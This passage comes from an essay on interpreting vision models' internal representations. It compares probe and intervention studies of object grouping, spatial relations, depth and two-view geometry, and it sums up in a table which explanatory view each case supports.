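Singal accepts that some fading is expected, since neighbouring patches look alike and their activations vary smoothly. He gives more weight to the level at which the curve settles, which he links to the kind of object. The probe wrongly joined patches from two different objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when the objects were of the same kind. Comparing the raw activations by cosine similarity gave a difference of only 5 to 6 points. He interprets the signal as a combination of a short-range link between neighbouring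 parts and a weaker link between objects of the same kind.

The signal depends partly on whether an outline continues from one patch to the next, a cue that people also use to group shapes, so similarity and closeness don't fully explain it. *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained probes on pictures of two identical random blobs with the same colour and texture, then tested them on versions with each blob's pieces scrambled. Scrambling kept the pieces in the same general area but broke up the outlines. The probes regularly did better on whole blobs, and the gap grew from the early to the middle layers.

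The two descriptions imply different errors. If the content is "same object", the model makes many regular mistakes about large objects and about two cars of the same type. If the content is "connected nearby parts, or things of the same kind", most of these responses are accurate. But this second description has the same defect as "wheel or café table", because it adds the failures to the content. To choose between them, we need evidence about how later layers use the signal. If it causes them to process two distant patches of a bus as parts of separate things, that is an error, and "same object" remains a reasonable description of the content they use. If they use the signal only over short distances, Singal's description is better. His study used only probes, and he names an intervention on position information as the natural next step.

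### Relations between objects

To recognise that two objects are the same kind of thing, or that one is to the left of another, a model must relate whole objects to each other. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori and colleagues studied the relations "same" and "different". Their simpler task shows two objects and asks whether they match in colour and shape. The harder task adds a second pair in the corner of the picture and asks whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of identical red circles therefore matches a pair of identical blue squares, so comparing colours and shapes across the pairs isn't enough.

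The researchers found two stages of processing in several, but not all, of the pretrained vision transformers. Early layers represent each object's properties separately, and later layers represent the relation between the objects fairly abstractly. A deficiency in either stage could prevent a model from learning the relation at all, and correcting it allowed models to solve simple versions of the tasks, which makes it more likely that both stages contribute to the answer.

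*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a spatial relation by changing activations directly. In a typical case, a picture shows a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the model has to name the colour of the left square. The researchers replace the activations for the left strip of the picture with those for the right strip of a second picture, and vice versa. They choose the second picture so that the colour in each strip stays the same and only the information about order changes. If the model relies on the order information, its answer should switch from red to blue.

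The researchers conclude that information about order is spread over background patches as well as the patches that show the squares. Someone who altered only the patches showing the objects could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the relation. The same risk applies to studies of grouping that look only at patches inside objects.

### Which view each case favours

Two-view geometry best supports the claim that structural correspondence is enough. An attention head sets its weights by comparing the activations of two patches, so it is sensitive to a relation between those activations. That relation matches one in the scene, and the camera estimates fail when researchers remove it from the model.

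Stable Diffusion's representation of the foreground object fits the view that explanations need recognisable features, since anyone can check in the picture whether a position is part of the object. Depth fits structural correspondence better, because the values preserve the order of distances. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether later layers compare one depth with another, so the values might work as separate detectors for "near" and "far". Object grouping partly fits both views, because the link between patches is a relation, but the tendency to join objects of the same kind follows categories that people can name.

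Each of these studies looked for a property that people can name or measure, so none could easily have favoured the view that the states behind outputs may be something people can neither name nor measure. Their results still leave room for other influences. Most of the variation in DINOv2's attention is unrelated to the grouping signal that Li and colleagues found, and the moved objects in Stable Diffusion only partly filled their new outlines.

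| Case | Is the information there? | Does it beat its baselines? | Does the output change as predicted? | Does the description survive rivals? | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground object in Stable Diffusion | Yes | Yes, including random weights | Largely, but without random changes for comparison | A general plan of the picture remains possible | Recognisable features |
| Depth in Stable Diffusion | Yes, judged by another model's estimates | Yes, including random weights | Yes for moving the depth map; only a few examples change distance | A general plan of the picture remains possible | Structural correspondence, weakly |
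| Two-view geometry | Yes, in all three models | Yes, against early layers in VGGT and Depth Anything 3 | Yes, camera estimates fail without the matching heads | Mostly, but learned expectations also supply matches | Structural correspondence |
| Overlap between views in VGGT | Yes, with a large trained readout | Yes, against cosine similarity and early layers | Untested | Depth may account for part of it | Structural correspondence, tentatively |
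| Patches of one object | Yes in DINOv2 and CLIP, barely in MAE | Yes, except in MAE | Partly, since DINOv2's training error rises | "Same object" fits poorly at long distances | Mixed |
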